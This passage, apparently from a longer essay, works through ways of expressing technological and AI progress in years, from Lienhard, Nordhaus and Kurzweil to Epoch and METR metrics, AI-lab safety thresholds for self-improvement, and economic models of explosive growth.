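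About a third of the trends contained a large, robust discontinuity. That proportion is surely too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps and say their sample is probably heavily skewed towards them. They offer their results only as a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are. Gaps in the data could hide some discontinuities, but this seems unlikely to outweigh the bias from looking for jumps.

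Progress sometimes continues at a faster rate after a jump, so a given advance equals fewer years of progress. The temperature record for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before YBCO and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. YBCO's advance of about 57 kelvin was therefore about 140 years of progress at the old rate but only ten at the new one. A forecaster who keeps using the old rate will continue to report centuries of progress, even though such advances soon become normal at the new rate.

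### How rates differ between technologies and eras

The mechanical engineer Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, compared fourteen technologies by how much each improved in thirty years, which he took as an inventor's working life. He assumed that improvement was exponential. He left out the sizes of ships, bridges and buildings because he doubted that engineers were strongly motivated to increase size for its own sake. Three of AI Impacts' ten events concern these sizes. The last column of the table shows how many years of progress a tenfold improvement represents at his rates.

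| Technology and measure | Period | Improvement in 30 years | Tenfold improvement, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land transport, speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 times | 112 |
| Mechanical clocks, accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 times | 104 |
| Steam power, fuel efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 times | 75 |
| Light bulbs, light per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 times | 37 |
| Air transport, speed | 1884–1967 | 10 times | 30 |
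| Particle accelerators, energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 times | 6 |
| Computers, speed of addition | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion times | 2.5 |

A century of progress made clocks about ten times as accurate, whereas computers improving at their early rate for a century would become 10^40 times as fast. A year of progress in one technology therefore isn't equivalent to a year of progress in another, or in technology as a whole.

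Lienhard concluded that each technology keeps improving at the rate it starts with, and that newer technologies start at faster rates. He found that before the 1830s, technologies roughly doubled in quality over a working life. After that, a technology that began 36 years later than another took less time to improve by the same amount, by a factor of e (about 2.7). He calculated that a device invented in 1979 should improve 5-million-fold in a decade. If his curve is extended to 2026, a device invented that year should improve about 280-fold every year.

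He thought an enormous amount of data supported this, but only four of his fourteen technologies began before 1830. His newer examples also cover shorter periods, such as 17 years for printed circuits compared with 520 for clocks, so he was partly comparing long averages with early bursts of improvement.

Lienhard's claim that rates stay constant is doubtful even for land transport. AI Impacts found that the land speed record rose by 1.8 miles per hour a year shortly before jet-powered cars and by 164 afterwards. Lienhard's table has only two cars after 1907, which reached 301 miles per hour in 1935 and 614 in 1965, so it can't show whether the speed rose steadily between those years.

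Computing has a more detailed record. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist Nordhaus (2007) compared machines with a person calculating by hand, whose speed he set at 1. He measured early machines by how long they took to add numbers, and modern ones by their scores on sets of demanding programs. Computing power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion between 1850 and 2006, an average of 18.3% a year.

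That average spans a sharp break in growth, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. Before then, performance grew by around 3% a year, probably not much faster than productivity in the rest of the economy. As late as 1946, an abacus champion in Tokyo added columns of numbers faster than the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan. After the break, performance grew much faster but unevenly.

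A thousandfold improvement in computing is thus 230 years of progress at the pre-war rate, 38 years at the average rate since 1850 and 13 years at the rate between the 1980s and the 1990s. The number of years also depends on whether we measure power or cost. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the power of the typical machine grew by only 8% a year, while the cost of a computation fell by 29% a year. At those rates, a thousandfold improvement would be 87 years of progress in power but 24 in cost. The spread of personal computers, which were cheaper and weaker than mainframes, probably explains much of the difference.

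### When the rate keeps rising

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) predicted that the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 rate. He believed that the rate of progress doubles roughly every decade, so each calendar year would count as more years of progress at that fixed rate than the year before.

If progress starts at one year per calendar year and its rate doubles every T years, the total after N years is

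(T/ln 2) × (2^(N/T) − 1)

With T = 10 and N = 100, this is 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's higher figure matches a cruder calculation that applies the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460.

Kurzweil's other figures mostly fit the same steps. The table includes figures from a later talk, which the Long Now Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil* summarises, and from his article *Reinventing humanity*.

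| Kurzweil's claim | Continuous growth | Ten-year steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years of progress in the next 100 | 14,800 | 20,460 |
| 10,000 years in the next 90 | 7,400 | 10,220 |
| 100 years in the next 25 | 67 | 100 |
| 25 years in the twentieth century (20 in the later article) | 14 | 20 |

*Reinventing humanity* also says that the first 20 years of progress after 2000 would take 14 calendar years and the next 20 would take 7. Continuous growth gives about 13 and 7 years, and the steps give 10 and 5, so Kurzweil does not seem to have used one method throughout.

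Calculating in steps overstates the total by 39%, but a small change in the doubling time matters more. With continuous growth, a doubling time of 9.5 years gives 20,000 years of progress for the century, one of 12 years gives about 5,600, and one of 20 years gives about 900. Kurzweil described the doubling time as approximate and thought the acceleration was itself speeding up, so the difference between 14,800 and 20,460 matters little to his argument. His argument does need good evidence that the doubling time is close to ten years and will stay there.

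CITP's *How Much Progress?*, a post on a Princeton University blog, objects that if the rate of progress doubles every decade, there was as much progress from 1992 to 2002 as in all of human history from a million BCE to 1992. This follows if the doubling time has always been ten years. Kurzweil could reply that the rate used to double more slowly, which would leave more of the total in the distant past. The objection is harder to answer for the twentieth century, which his own figures cover. They imply that there was roughly as much progress in the 1990s as in the previous ninety years, which included antibiotics, aeroplanes, nuclear power and the computer.

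Kurzweil's main evidence for the doubling is the shrinking interval between milestones, which depends on who chooses the milestones. He also cites computing speed per dollar, which he says doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966 and every year by 2001. Nordhaus also finds a doubling time of about a year for the 1990s and early 2000s. But he finds that the cost of computing fell by only about 5% a year between the early twentieth century and the 1940s, which halves it in 13 years. Their figures need not match exactly, because Nordhaus uses the median machine of each period and Kurzweil uses a selection of famous ones, but a gap this wide makes the early part of Kurzweil's acceleration doubtful.

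Measuring progress by income per person gives far fewer years than counting milestones does. Income per person in the United States has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820. If that continues, and a year of progress means a 1.7% rise, the twenty-first century will bring 100 years of progress. If a year of progress instead means the dollar increase in income in 2000, the century will bring about 260 years, because 1.7% of a larger income is more dollars. By Kurzweil's count, the years from 2001 to 2026 should already have brought a century of progress, but income in the leading economies has not accelerated that way.

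### Lags behind a leader

Comparing a follower with a leader's actual history also expresses progress in years, without the need to choose a reference rate. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) measures how many years earlier the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country did in a given year. In 1990, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, so its lag was 41 years. Spain's lag in personal computers in 2002 was 13 years.

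Where the American records have gaps, Comin and colleagues interpolate linearly between the two nearest records. If the United States had 100 telephones per thousand people in 1940 and 120 in 1950, a country with 110 now is at the American level of 1945. Because use of a technology can fall and recover, they take the last time the United States passed a given level. The result does not depend on the units, and only the leading country needs a long historical record.

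The method also works for income. China's income per person in 2000 was at the American level of 1894, a lag of 106 years. Mexico's lag was 60 years, and France and Japan each had a lag of 14. When Comin and colleagues measured technology by use per person, the lags were often comparable to those in income, and countries with a long lag in one usually had a long lag in the other. The economist David Weil had argued that lags in technology must be much shorter than lags in income, since producers in India already used computers and mobile phones. Comin and colleagues replied that the number of computers and phones matters too.

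Average lags are much shorter for recent technologies, but a lag can't exceed the technology's age. The last column of the table therefore divides each average lag by that age, using the invention dates that Comin and colleagues give.

| Technology | Year measured | Age in years | Average lag in years | Lag as share of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones | 1970 | 94 | 63 | 67% |
| Cars | 1990 | 105 | 66 | 63% |
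| Electricity | 1990 | 108 | 58 | 54% |
| Personal computers | 2002 | 29 | 18 | 62% |
| Internet | 2002 | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| Mobile phones | 2002 | 29 | 8 | 28% |

Relative to their age, personal computers lagged about as much as cars. Mobile phones look different, partly because people in 32 of the 145 countries used them more than Americans did. Comin and colleagues thought it was too early to tell whether lags were getting shorter. Ten years later, Comin (2016) argued in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* that new technologies reach poor countries faster and faster, but that these countries still struggle to use them as intensively as rich countries do. A country can therefore have a short lag in years if we measure when a technology arrived, but a long one if we measure how much people use it.

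Changes in a lag show how fast a follower is moving through the leader's history. South Korea's income lag fell from 183 years in 1950 to 34 in 2000, so in 50 years it covered 199 years of American progress, from the American income level of 1767 to that of 1966. Argentina's lag grew from 16 years to 59 over the same period, so it covered only seven years of American progress. China covered 260 years, from the American level of 1634 to that of 1894, but most of those years were before 1820, when American incomes were growing slowly. Slow growth in the reference period inflates the figure, as it does for the pyramids and the Eiffel Tower.

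South Korea shows that a country can make two centuries of progress in fifty years by adopting what others have already developed. The leading country has no one to copy, and the lag method can't measure its progress.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures how far open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones, which companies keep on their own servers. It scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months.

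"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. Requiring a higher score outright would raise the lag to six months. The average gap was 8 points on the index, which Epoch compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so measuring the gap by OpenAI's release dates gives a lag about twice Epoch's main estimate.

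The lag also depends on the test and on which models are compared. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models trail closed ones by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch thinks its estimate of the lag for open models may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because companies do not always release their best closed models.

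Even a clear lag may be assigned to more than one date. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of o1-preview, a closed model that OpenAI released in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, an open model that matched it on one measure 4.3 months later. Open models were 4.3 months behind in January 2025 if we look back from R1's release, or in September 2024 if we look forward from o1-preview's. Only the forward-looking lag describes the newest closed model's present lead, and nobody can measure it until an open model catches up.

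## Years of AI progress and centuries of general technological progress

Expressing the progress of the newest AI models in years requires a reference rate, because there are no more advanced models to compare them with. Forecasters at the research group Forethought use the growth of effective compute for AI. For technology as a whole, they use the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) and measure progress in centuries.

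### A year of effective compute

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Forethought counts a tenfold increase in effective compute as one year of AI progress, because the effective compute used to train leading models has recently grown by about that much each year. A thousandfold increase is therefore three years of progress and a millionfold increase is six.

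Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from computing power and half from software, which includes training data and fine-tuning as well as algorithms. Because gains multiply, half of a year's tenfold gain is a factor of √10, or about 3.2. At that rate, software alone would take six years to produce a thousandfold gain, which is equivalent to three years of AI progress. Forethought is forecasting a period in which AI improves its own software while the supply of chips stays fixed. Three years of AI progress in one year would then require software to improve six times as fast as it has recently. Forethought puts the probability of a speedup at least that large at about 60%.

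The tenfold rate is a round number that depends on what counts as progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while better algorithms have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these amount to 13.5-fold growth a year. They add another factor of three for improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to use tools or to reason for longer, though this figure comes from an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic. That brings the total to about 40-fold a year, so a thousandfold gain represents 1.9 years of progress instead of three. Software accounts for 42% of progress without the extra factor and 59% with it, so Forethought's assumption of one half lies between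 these estimates.

To convert an advance into years of progress, the advance and the reference rate must be measured in the same way. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that effective training compute grew by a factor of 100,000 to a million between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years apart. At a rate of tenfold a year, that is five or six years of progress. Including later improvements brings the factor closer to ten million. That would be seven years of progress at the same rate, but only 4.4 years at 40-fold a year.

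Forethought's own model measures software improvements differently, by how many extra AI researchers they are worth. Software doubles every three months by that measure, while the computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level halves every six months. The first measure grows faster because a more capable AI model is worth more than a second copy of the old one. A tenfold improvement in software is therefore about 10 months of progress on the first measure and 20 months on the second.

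Forethought illustrates these units with the gaps between OpenAI's models, giving about three years from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT and another three from ChatGPT to the reasoning model o3. (The second gap was under two and a half years.) A year of effective compute will keep the same meaning only if each doubling continues to improve capabilities as much as it has so far. Forethought assumes that it will, but acknowledges that developers may now have to spend much of their computing power on producing good training data, which they didn't need to do before.

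### Index points and task horizons

Test results can be used to measure AI progress without estimating computing power. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Epoch gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, a score of 167. The 17-point gain is 1.1 years of progress at the recent rate and 2.2 years at the earlier one. The releases were 13 months apart, so AI advanced at either normal speed or twice normal speed, depending on which period is the baseline.

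METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's task horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but every 196 days on average since 2019. Each doubling therefore counts as 89 days of progress at the recent rate and 196 days at the average rate since 2019.

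The table applies both measures to several pairs of models. The slower rates are the index's growth before April 2024 and the horizon's average growth since 2019.

| Advance | Measure | Gain | Calendar years | Years at recent rate | Years at slower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Epoch's index | 24 points | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | METR's task horizon | 5.9 doublings | 2.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
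| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | METR's task horizon | 2.4 doublings | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | Epoch's index | 17 points | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The estimated number of years of progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 depends little on the measure, but changing the reference rate doubles it. The measures agree partly because Epoch and METR estimated their rates from many of the same models and years.

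Each measure also has its own weaknesses. An index point has no natural size, and combining the tests differently would stretch some parts of the scale and shrink others. A doubling of the task horizon is easier to interpret, but METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks of that length, so it has published no comparable figure for GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary errors matter less. For example, when METR corrected its method in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, which is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the recent rate.

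### Speedups as safety thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI both use speedups in AI progress to decide when they need stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July includes a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The threshold also applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress in AI capabilities, as long as automated research is a plausible cause and the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

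Anthropic defines progress as "twice as fast" when two years of baseline progress happen in one year. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, effective compute grows 9-fold, and progress twice as fast would mean 81-fold growth in a year. Growth of 18-fold, twice the usual 9-fold, would be only 1.3 years of progress.

In the October 2024 version, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, the baseline was the average growth in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model between early 2018 and early 2024. In February 2026 Anthropic kept the period but referred only to "AI progress". The July version has no fixed period. It requires progress to be both twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

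Anthropic does not specify how to measure this, but Epoch's index shows how much the baseline matters. Doubling the rate from before April 2024 would mean about 16 points a year, hardly more than the recent pace, while doubling the recent pace would mean 30. Under the July wording, the choice of baseline depends partly on whether AI had already made a significant contribution to research after April 2024.

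In April 2026 Anthropic also clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress in capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. These differ greatly under Forethought's assumptions. If computing power supplies half of progress and keeps growing as usual, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Forethought's median estimate is that twice as many AI researchers working in parallel would speed up software progress by only 23% without more computing power for experiments. Tripling the speed would then take about 39 times as many researchers.

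OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In a separate document on its legal obligations, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described the framework as still the foundation of its approach. As worded in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the High level for AI self-improvement is defined by how much a model helps each OpenAI researcher. This is closer to the researcher productivity that Anthropic excludes.

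A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a "generational model improvement" five times as fast as before and keeps up that pace for several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI has defined neither "generational improvement" nor "several months". The objection is fair, because the length of a generation depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.5 came over eight months after GPT-5 and scored about 8 points higher on Epoch's index, while GPT-6 Astra came 13 months after GPT-5 and scored 17 points higher. At five times the speed, a generation could take about seven weeks or about eleven.

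The same critique proposes that companies halt when METR's task horizon reaches two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months is about 330 working hours, or 4.4 doublings from 16 hours. Those doublings would take 13 months at the recent rate and 28 months at the average rate since 2019. The proposal is more precise than OpenAI's wording, but METR would need much longer test tasks before anyone could apply it.

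### The argument for a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. This period would start soon after AI systems together contribute as much to research as all human researchers do. They call this point parity and consider it likely within the next two decades.

They begin with the growth of research effort. The number of human researchers, adjusted for their productivity, grows by about 4% a year. To estimate how fast AI research effort grows, they multiply two trends. The first is the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. In late 2022 OpenAI charged $20 to process a million tokens, or word fragments, with GPT-3.5, and by early 2025 a better model cost about $0.04 for the same amount. They treat this as a tenfold improvement each year. The second is the computing power available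 for running models, which grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year than the year before, even if no individual AI became more capable.

At that rate, an AI population equivalent to 100,000 expert researchers would grow to match the world's roughly ten million human researchers in 17 months. MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI effort is growing 600 times faster than human effort, which they get by dividing 2,400% by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a smaller ratio of about 82, since AI effort would double every 2.6 months and human effort every 18 years.

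The 25-fold figure may be too high. Prices can fall because companies accept lower profits, and MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a theoretical result that halving a model's running cost takes four times as much effective training compute. Tenfold growth in effective compute would then cut running costs only 3.2-fold, and AI research effort would grow 8-fold a year. They also note that 25-fold may be too low, since smarter AI researchers may be worth more than additional ones.

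Their conservative scenario assumes much slower growth after parity. Limits on electricity have stopped training runs from getting larger. Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power for running models doubles each year. AI research effort still grows 5-fold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. If AI research sets off a feedback loop in software while computing power is still growing, they expect 25-fold annual growth to continue, for a total increase of about 10^14-fold over the decade.

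### How much research a century of progress takes

Increasing research effort ten-million-fold would increase progress by a smaller factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse convert effort into progress with the idea production function, using values based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. That paper found that the effective number of researchers had grown about twentyfold since 1930 while technology kept advancing at roughly the same rate, so each researcher contributed only about a twentieth as much to growth as a researcher in 1930 did.

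This record gives a good estimate of the ratio between the function's two exponents, but not of each one separately. To explain the fall in productivity, β has to be 3.1 if no work is duplicated (λ = 1), or 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The returns to research, r, are about 0.32 in either case. MacAskill and Moorhouse use λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4. With these values, 4% growth in research effort produces TFP growth of 0.75 × 4% / 2.4, or 1.25% a year.

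Making a century of progress in a decade then requires more research effort for two reasons. First, ideas get harder to find. Over a century of normal progress, research effort has to grow by 4% a year, or about 50-fold in total, to keep up the pace, and the same 50-fold increase is needed however quickly the century's worth of ideas arrives. Second, researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so making progress ten times as fast takes 10^(1/0.75), or about 22, times as much effort at any one time. Multiplying the two factors gives about 1,100.

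MacAskill and Moorhouse's own figure is about 600, which is lower because they approximate a century of 4% growth as ten years of 40% growth, and that multiplies effort only 29-fold. The difference hardly affects their argument, since they later use a figure of 1,000 and expect effort to grow at least ten-million-fold. They calculate that their conservative scenario would multiply TFP by about 50, as much as it would grow in more than 300 years at the normal rate.

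Uncertainty about the amount of duplicated work doesn't change the conclusion either. Without duplication, a century of progress in a decade would take about 500 times the present effort. If λ were 0.5, the lowest value MacAskill and Moorhouse consider plausible, it would take about 5,000 times.

A bigger uncertainty is whether the function itself still applies. Bloom and colleagues observed a twentyfold increase in research effort over most of a century, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to a ten-million-fold increase in ten years. In a note, they consider an alternative suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which growth rises with the logarithm of research effort. Once all the work that can be done in parallel is covered, additional researchers add almost nothing. Under this equation, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises the growth rate about 13-fold by the end of the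 decade, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear. The case is weaker still because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort rises at a steady rate, growth averages about seven times the normal rate, so the decade brings about 70 years of progress, or less if ideas get harder to find.

### Experiments and institutions

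Research also needs laboratories, materials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and everything else a weight of 0.3, based on the share of American research spending that goes to labour. If the other inputs do not grow at all, the amount of thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade rises from 1,100 times the present level to about 22,000 times. They allow for 10,000 times. Both 10,000 and 22,000 are far below ten million, so in this model a shortage of laboratories would not prevent the acceleration.

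That result depends on the assumption that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 1 in this model. If it were 0.5 instead, with the same weights, unlimited thinking would raise total research input only 3.3-fold, and progress would initially be about 2.5 times as fast as now. Achieving a century of progress in a decade would then require laboratories and other physical inputs to grow about 330-fold over that decade, doubling every 14 months.

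MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on choosing the most useful experiments. Society would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, and robots could eventually run them. These are good reasons to expect each laboratory to achieve much more. But people or robots would still have to build the laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a power plant or high-tech factory takes one to three years to build, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. If laboratories take as long, their number could double every 14 months for a decade, but only if construction times are near the fast end of that range.

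Some steps take a fixed amount of time. Testing whether a drug prevents disease over five years takes at least five years, whatever the budget, so researchers could complete at most two such trials in succession during the decade. Institutions have fixed schedules too. In 2020, the American drug regulator met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their final trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that part of the reason was a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, a one-month wait would span ten months' worth of normal progress.

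These obstacles make a century of technological progress in a decade much less certain than it seems from the difference between 1,100 and ten million. MacAskill and Moorhouse say only that it is more likely than not if developers keep scaling up AI and do not agree to slow down. The step from research effort to technological progress is the weakest in their argument, because the evidence for it comes from an economy in which the amounts of thinking and experimentation grew together.

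### A century of progress in economic terms

Whether a century of technological progress in a decade counts as explosive growth, defined as a tenfold acceleration, depends on the measure of progress. Productivity that grows 1% a year increases by a factor of 2.7 in a century. The same increase in a decade requires growth of 10.5% a year. The table gives the same calculation for other reference rates.

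| Measure | Reference rate | Increase in a century | Yearly growth needed in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, round figure | 1% | 2.7 times | 10.5% |
| TFP, MacAskill and Moorhouse | 1.25% | 3.5 times | 13.2% |
| American income per person | 1.7% | 5.4 times | 18.4% |
| Gross world product | 3% | 19 times | 34% |

Only the last row meets the 30% threshold for explosive growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation uses the second row, so their century of technological progress could arrive in a decade without explosive growth in output. Output would grow faster than TFP as people invested in more machines, and much faster if AI also added workers.

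MacAskill and Moorhouse introduce the idea by listing developments from 1925 to 2025, including quantum theory, penicillin, the atomic bomb, the internet and new theories of ethics. TFP rose 3.5-fold over the same period, but it does not measure these developments. If AI made existing factories and offices 3.5 times as productive in a decade, that decade would count as a century of progress by this measure, even if it produced no comparable discoveries.

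The average also leaves out differences between fields. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics, computer science and computational biology to accelerate most, and particle physics and drug development to lag behind. Like Davidson, they think the fastest fields could make up for the slowest, but the fastest fields can need to advance enormously to do so. If all progress happens in one part of the economy, and each part is weighted by its share of output, a part that makes up half the economy has to become 12 times as productive in the decade for overall TFP to rise 3.5-fold. A part that makes up a fifth of the economy has to become about 500 times as productive, and one that makes up a tenth, about 250,000 times.

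Even that may not be enough, because a part of the economy that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of output. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of farming, which now accounts for less than 1% of American output because people did not want much more food as it became cheaper. Computing has improved more than a trillionfold since the nineteenth century, by Nordhaus's estimate, while income per person in the United States kept growing at its usual pace.

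AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, shows that fields can progress at very different rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years to produce as many protein structures as AlphaFold did in one year. By that count, one branch of biology made 80 years of progress in a year, but medicine did not advance by 80 years, because researchers still have to find out what the proteins do, design drugs that act on them and test those drugs on people.

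Human decision-making would probably speed up the least. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup in technology to living through the past century while awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but legislatures, courts and voters would still have only ten years to respond to a century of new technology.

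## Economic models in which AI replaces labour

For output to grow by 30% a year, AI would probably have to add workers as well as ideas. A century of technological progress in a decade would not be enough by itself. Standard models of economic growth can show what would happen if AI did add workers, because they already describe how an economy turns part of its output into new capital.

### Workers that money can build

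In a typical model, output Y depends on technology A, labour L and capital K:

Y = A·L^0.7·K^0.3

Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, since people could copy every factory and its staff. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23%. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops, which stops helping once nobody is free to use another one. An economy with a fixed workforce therefore can't keep growing just by reinvesting its output.

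Now suppose that an AI system, with a robot body where necessary, can do any job a person can, and that it costs c dollars to build. Investment can then add workers as well as machines. If both double, output doubles, and the larger output pays for twice as much investment. Growth no longer fades, even if technology stands still. Once AI workers greatly outnumber people, the growth rate settles at a constant level. Rearranging the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive for the American economy gives

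g = 0.3 × s × (150,000/c)^0.7

where s is the share of output that the economy saves. With s at 20% and c at $15,000, this gives their figure of about 30% a year.

Predicted growth depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate this cost at $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a best guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. A higher estimate of 10^16 would raise the cost to $150,000 and cut growth to 6%. Their estimate also excludes robots. If every AI worker needed a state-of-the-art industrial robot, which costs around $100,000, growth would be about 7%. But computing prices have been halving about every two and a half years, and at $1,500 per worker the formula gives growth of 150% a year. The formula leaves out wear and obsolescence. If chips and machines lose 30% of their value each year, the economy has to save about 40% of its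 output, as some East Asian economies have done, to grow by 30% a year.

### Adding better technology

If technology improves by 1% a year for reasons outside the model, the growth rate also rises by 1% a year, from 30% to about 33% in a decade and 49% in fifty years. The growth rate rises without limit but does not become infinite in finite time.

Hyperbolic growth appears when AI workers also do the research. Suppose that output grows at a steady rate g and that a fixed share of it pays for research. Research effort then also grows at g, so technology grows at r·g, where r is the returns to research. Machines and AI workers grow at g as well. If doubling them multiplies output by 2^d, they add d·g to growth. Output should therefore grow at

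(r + d)·g

This equals g only if r + d = 1. If the sum is greater than 1, each round of growth makes the next one faster, and output grows hyperbolically.

With the American estimate of 0.32 for r, and d equal to 1, the sum is 1.32. When only technology increased research labour, r itself had to exceed 1 for growth to accelerate. Here any positive r is enough, because output can buy more researchers even when ideas get harder to find. Some inputs can't be built, however. If land has a weight of 10% in production, d falls to 0.9, but the sum is still well above 1. For growth not to accelerate, d would have to be below 0.68. In these models, higher output leads to more AI workers, much as it led to more children before birth rates fell.

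### Davidson's comparison of models

To test whether economics rules out explosive growth before 2100, Davidson took models that economists had designed to explain steady modern growth and changed them only by letting capital (including AI) replace labour more easily. The table shows the conditions under which growth then accelerates in each kind of model.

| Kind of model | Condition for accelerating growth |
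|---|---|
| Capital and labour have fixed weights | Capital's weight exceeds about 75% in both production and research |
| Elasticity of substitution can vary, technology comes from research | Elasticity between capital and labour exceeds 1, usually in both production and research |
| Elasticity can vary, technology improves from outside | Elasticity exceeds 1 in production, with no important fixed input |
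| Output requires many different tasks | AI automates a growing fraction of the remaining tasks each year, or all of them |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1, enough capital can make up for any shortage of workers. If it is below 1, a fixed workforce limits output however much capital there is.

Davidson trusts the model with fixed weights less than the others. Capital's weight was about 40% when he wrote and had risen by 5% in twenty years. Even if that means five percentage points, the remaining 35 points would take another 140 years at the same pace. He relies most on the task model, and concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation in production, research and the adoption of new technology. In an older model by Hanson, which assumes that the productivity of computers doubles every two years, full automation raises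 growth from 4.3% to 45% a year.

Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. He defines explosive growth as output per person growing by over 30% a year for more than ten years, beginning this century. He estimates a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job that a person can do remotely. Given such AI, he thinks there is an 80% chance that growth would tend to explode, as most of the models predict, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would prevent it. Multiplying these gives 27%, and he adds about one point for explosive growth from some other cause. He assigns 8% to growth peaking between 5% and 30%, 25% to growth staying roughly as it is, and 40% to slower growth.

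He says his 30% might have been 15% or 60% on another day, and his main conclusion is only that the probability is above 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the 30% as conditional on advanced AI, but his conditional figure is 60%. His 45% estimate for the arrival of advanced AI is probably the most outdated, since he made it before ChatGPT existed. Raising it to 90% would make the overall probability 54%.

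Davidson also adjusted Roodman's fitted curve, which starts from a growth rate about twice the actual one. In his version, each time output grows by a factor of 1.6, the current growth rate changes by a proportion drawn at random from past changes, with recent changes more likely to be drawn. The median date for the start of explosive growth moves from 2043 to 2093, with a 10% chance of a start by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens. Someone who accepts that growth speeds up as the economy gets larger therefore still has reason to expect explosive growth decades later than Roodman's model suggests.

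### What the reviewers thought

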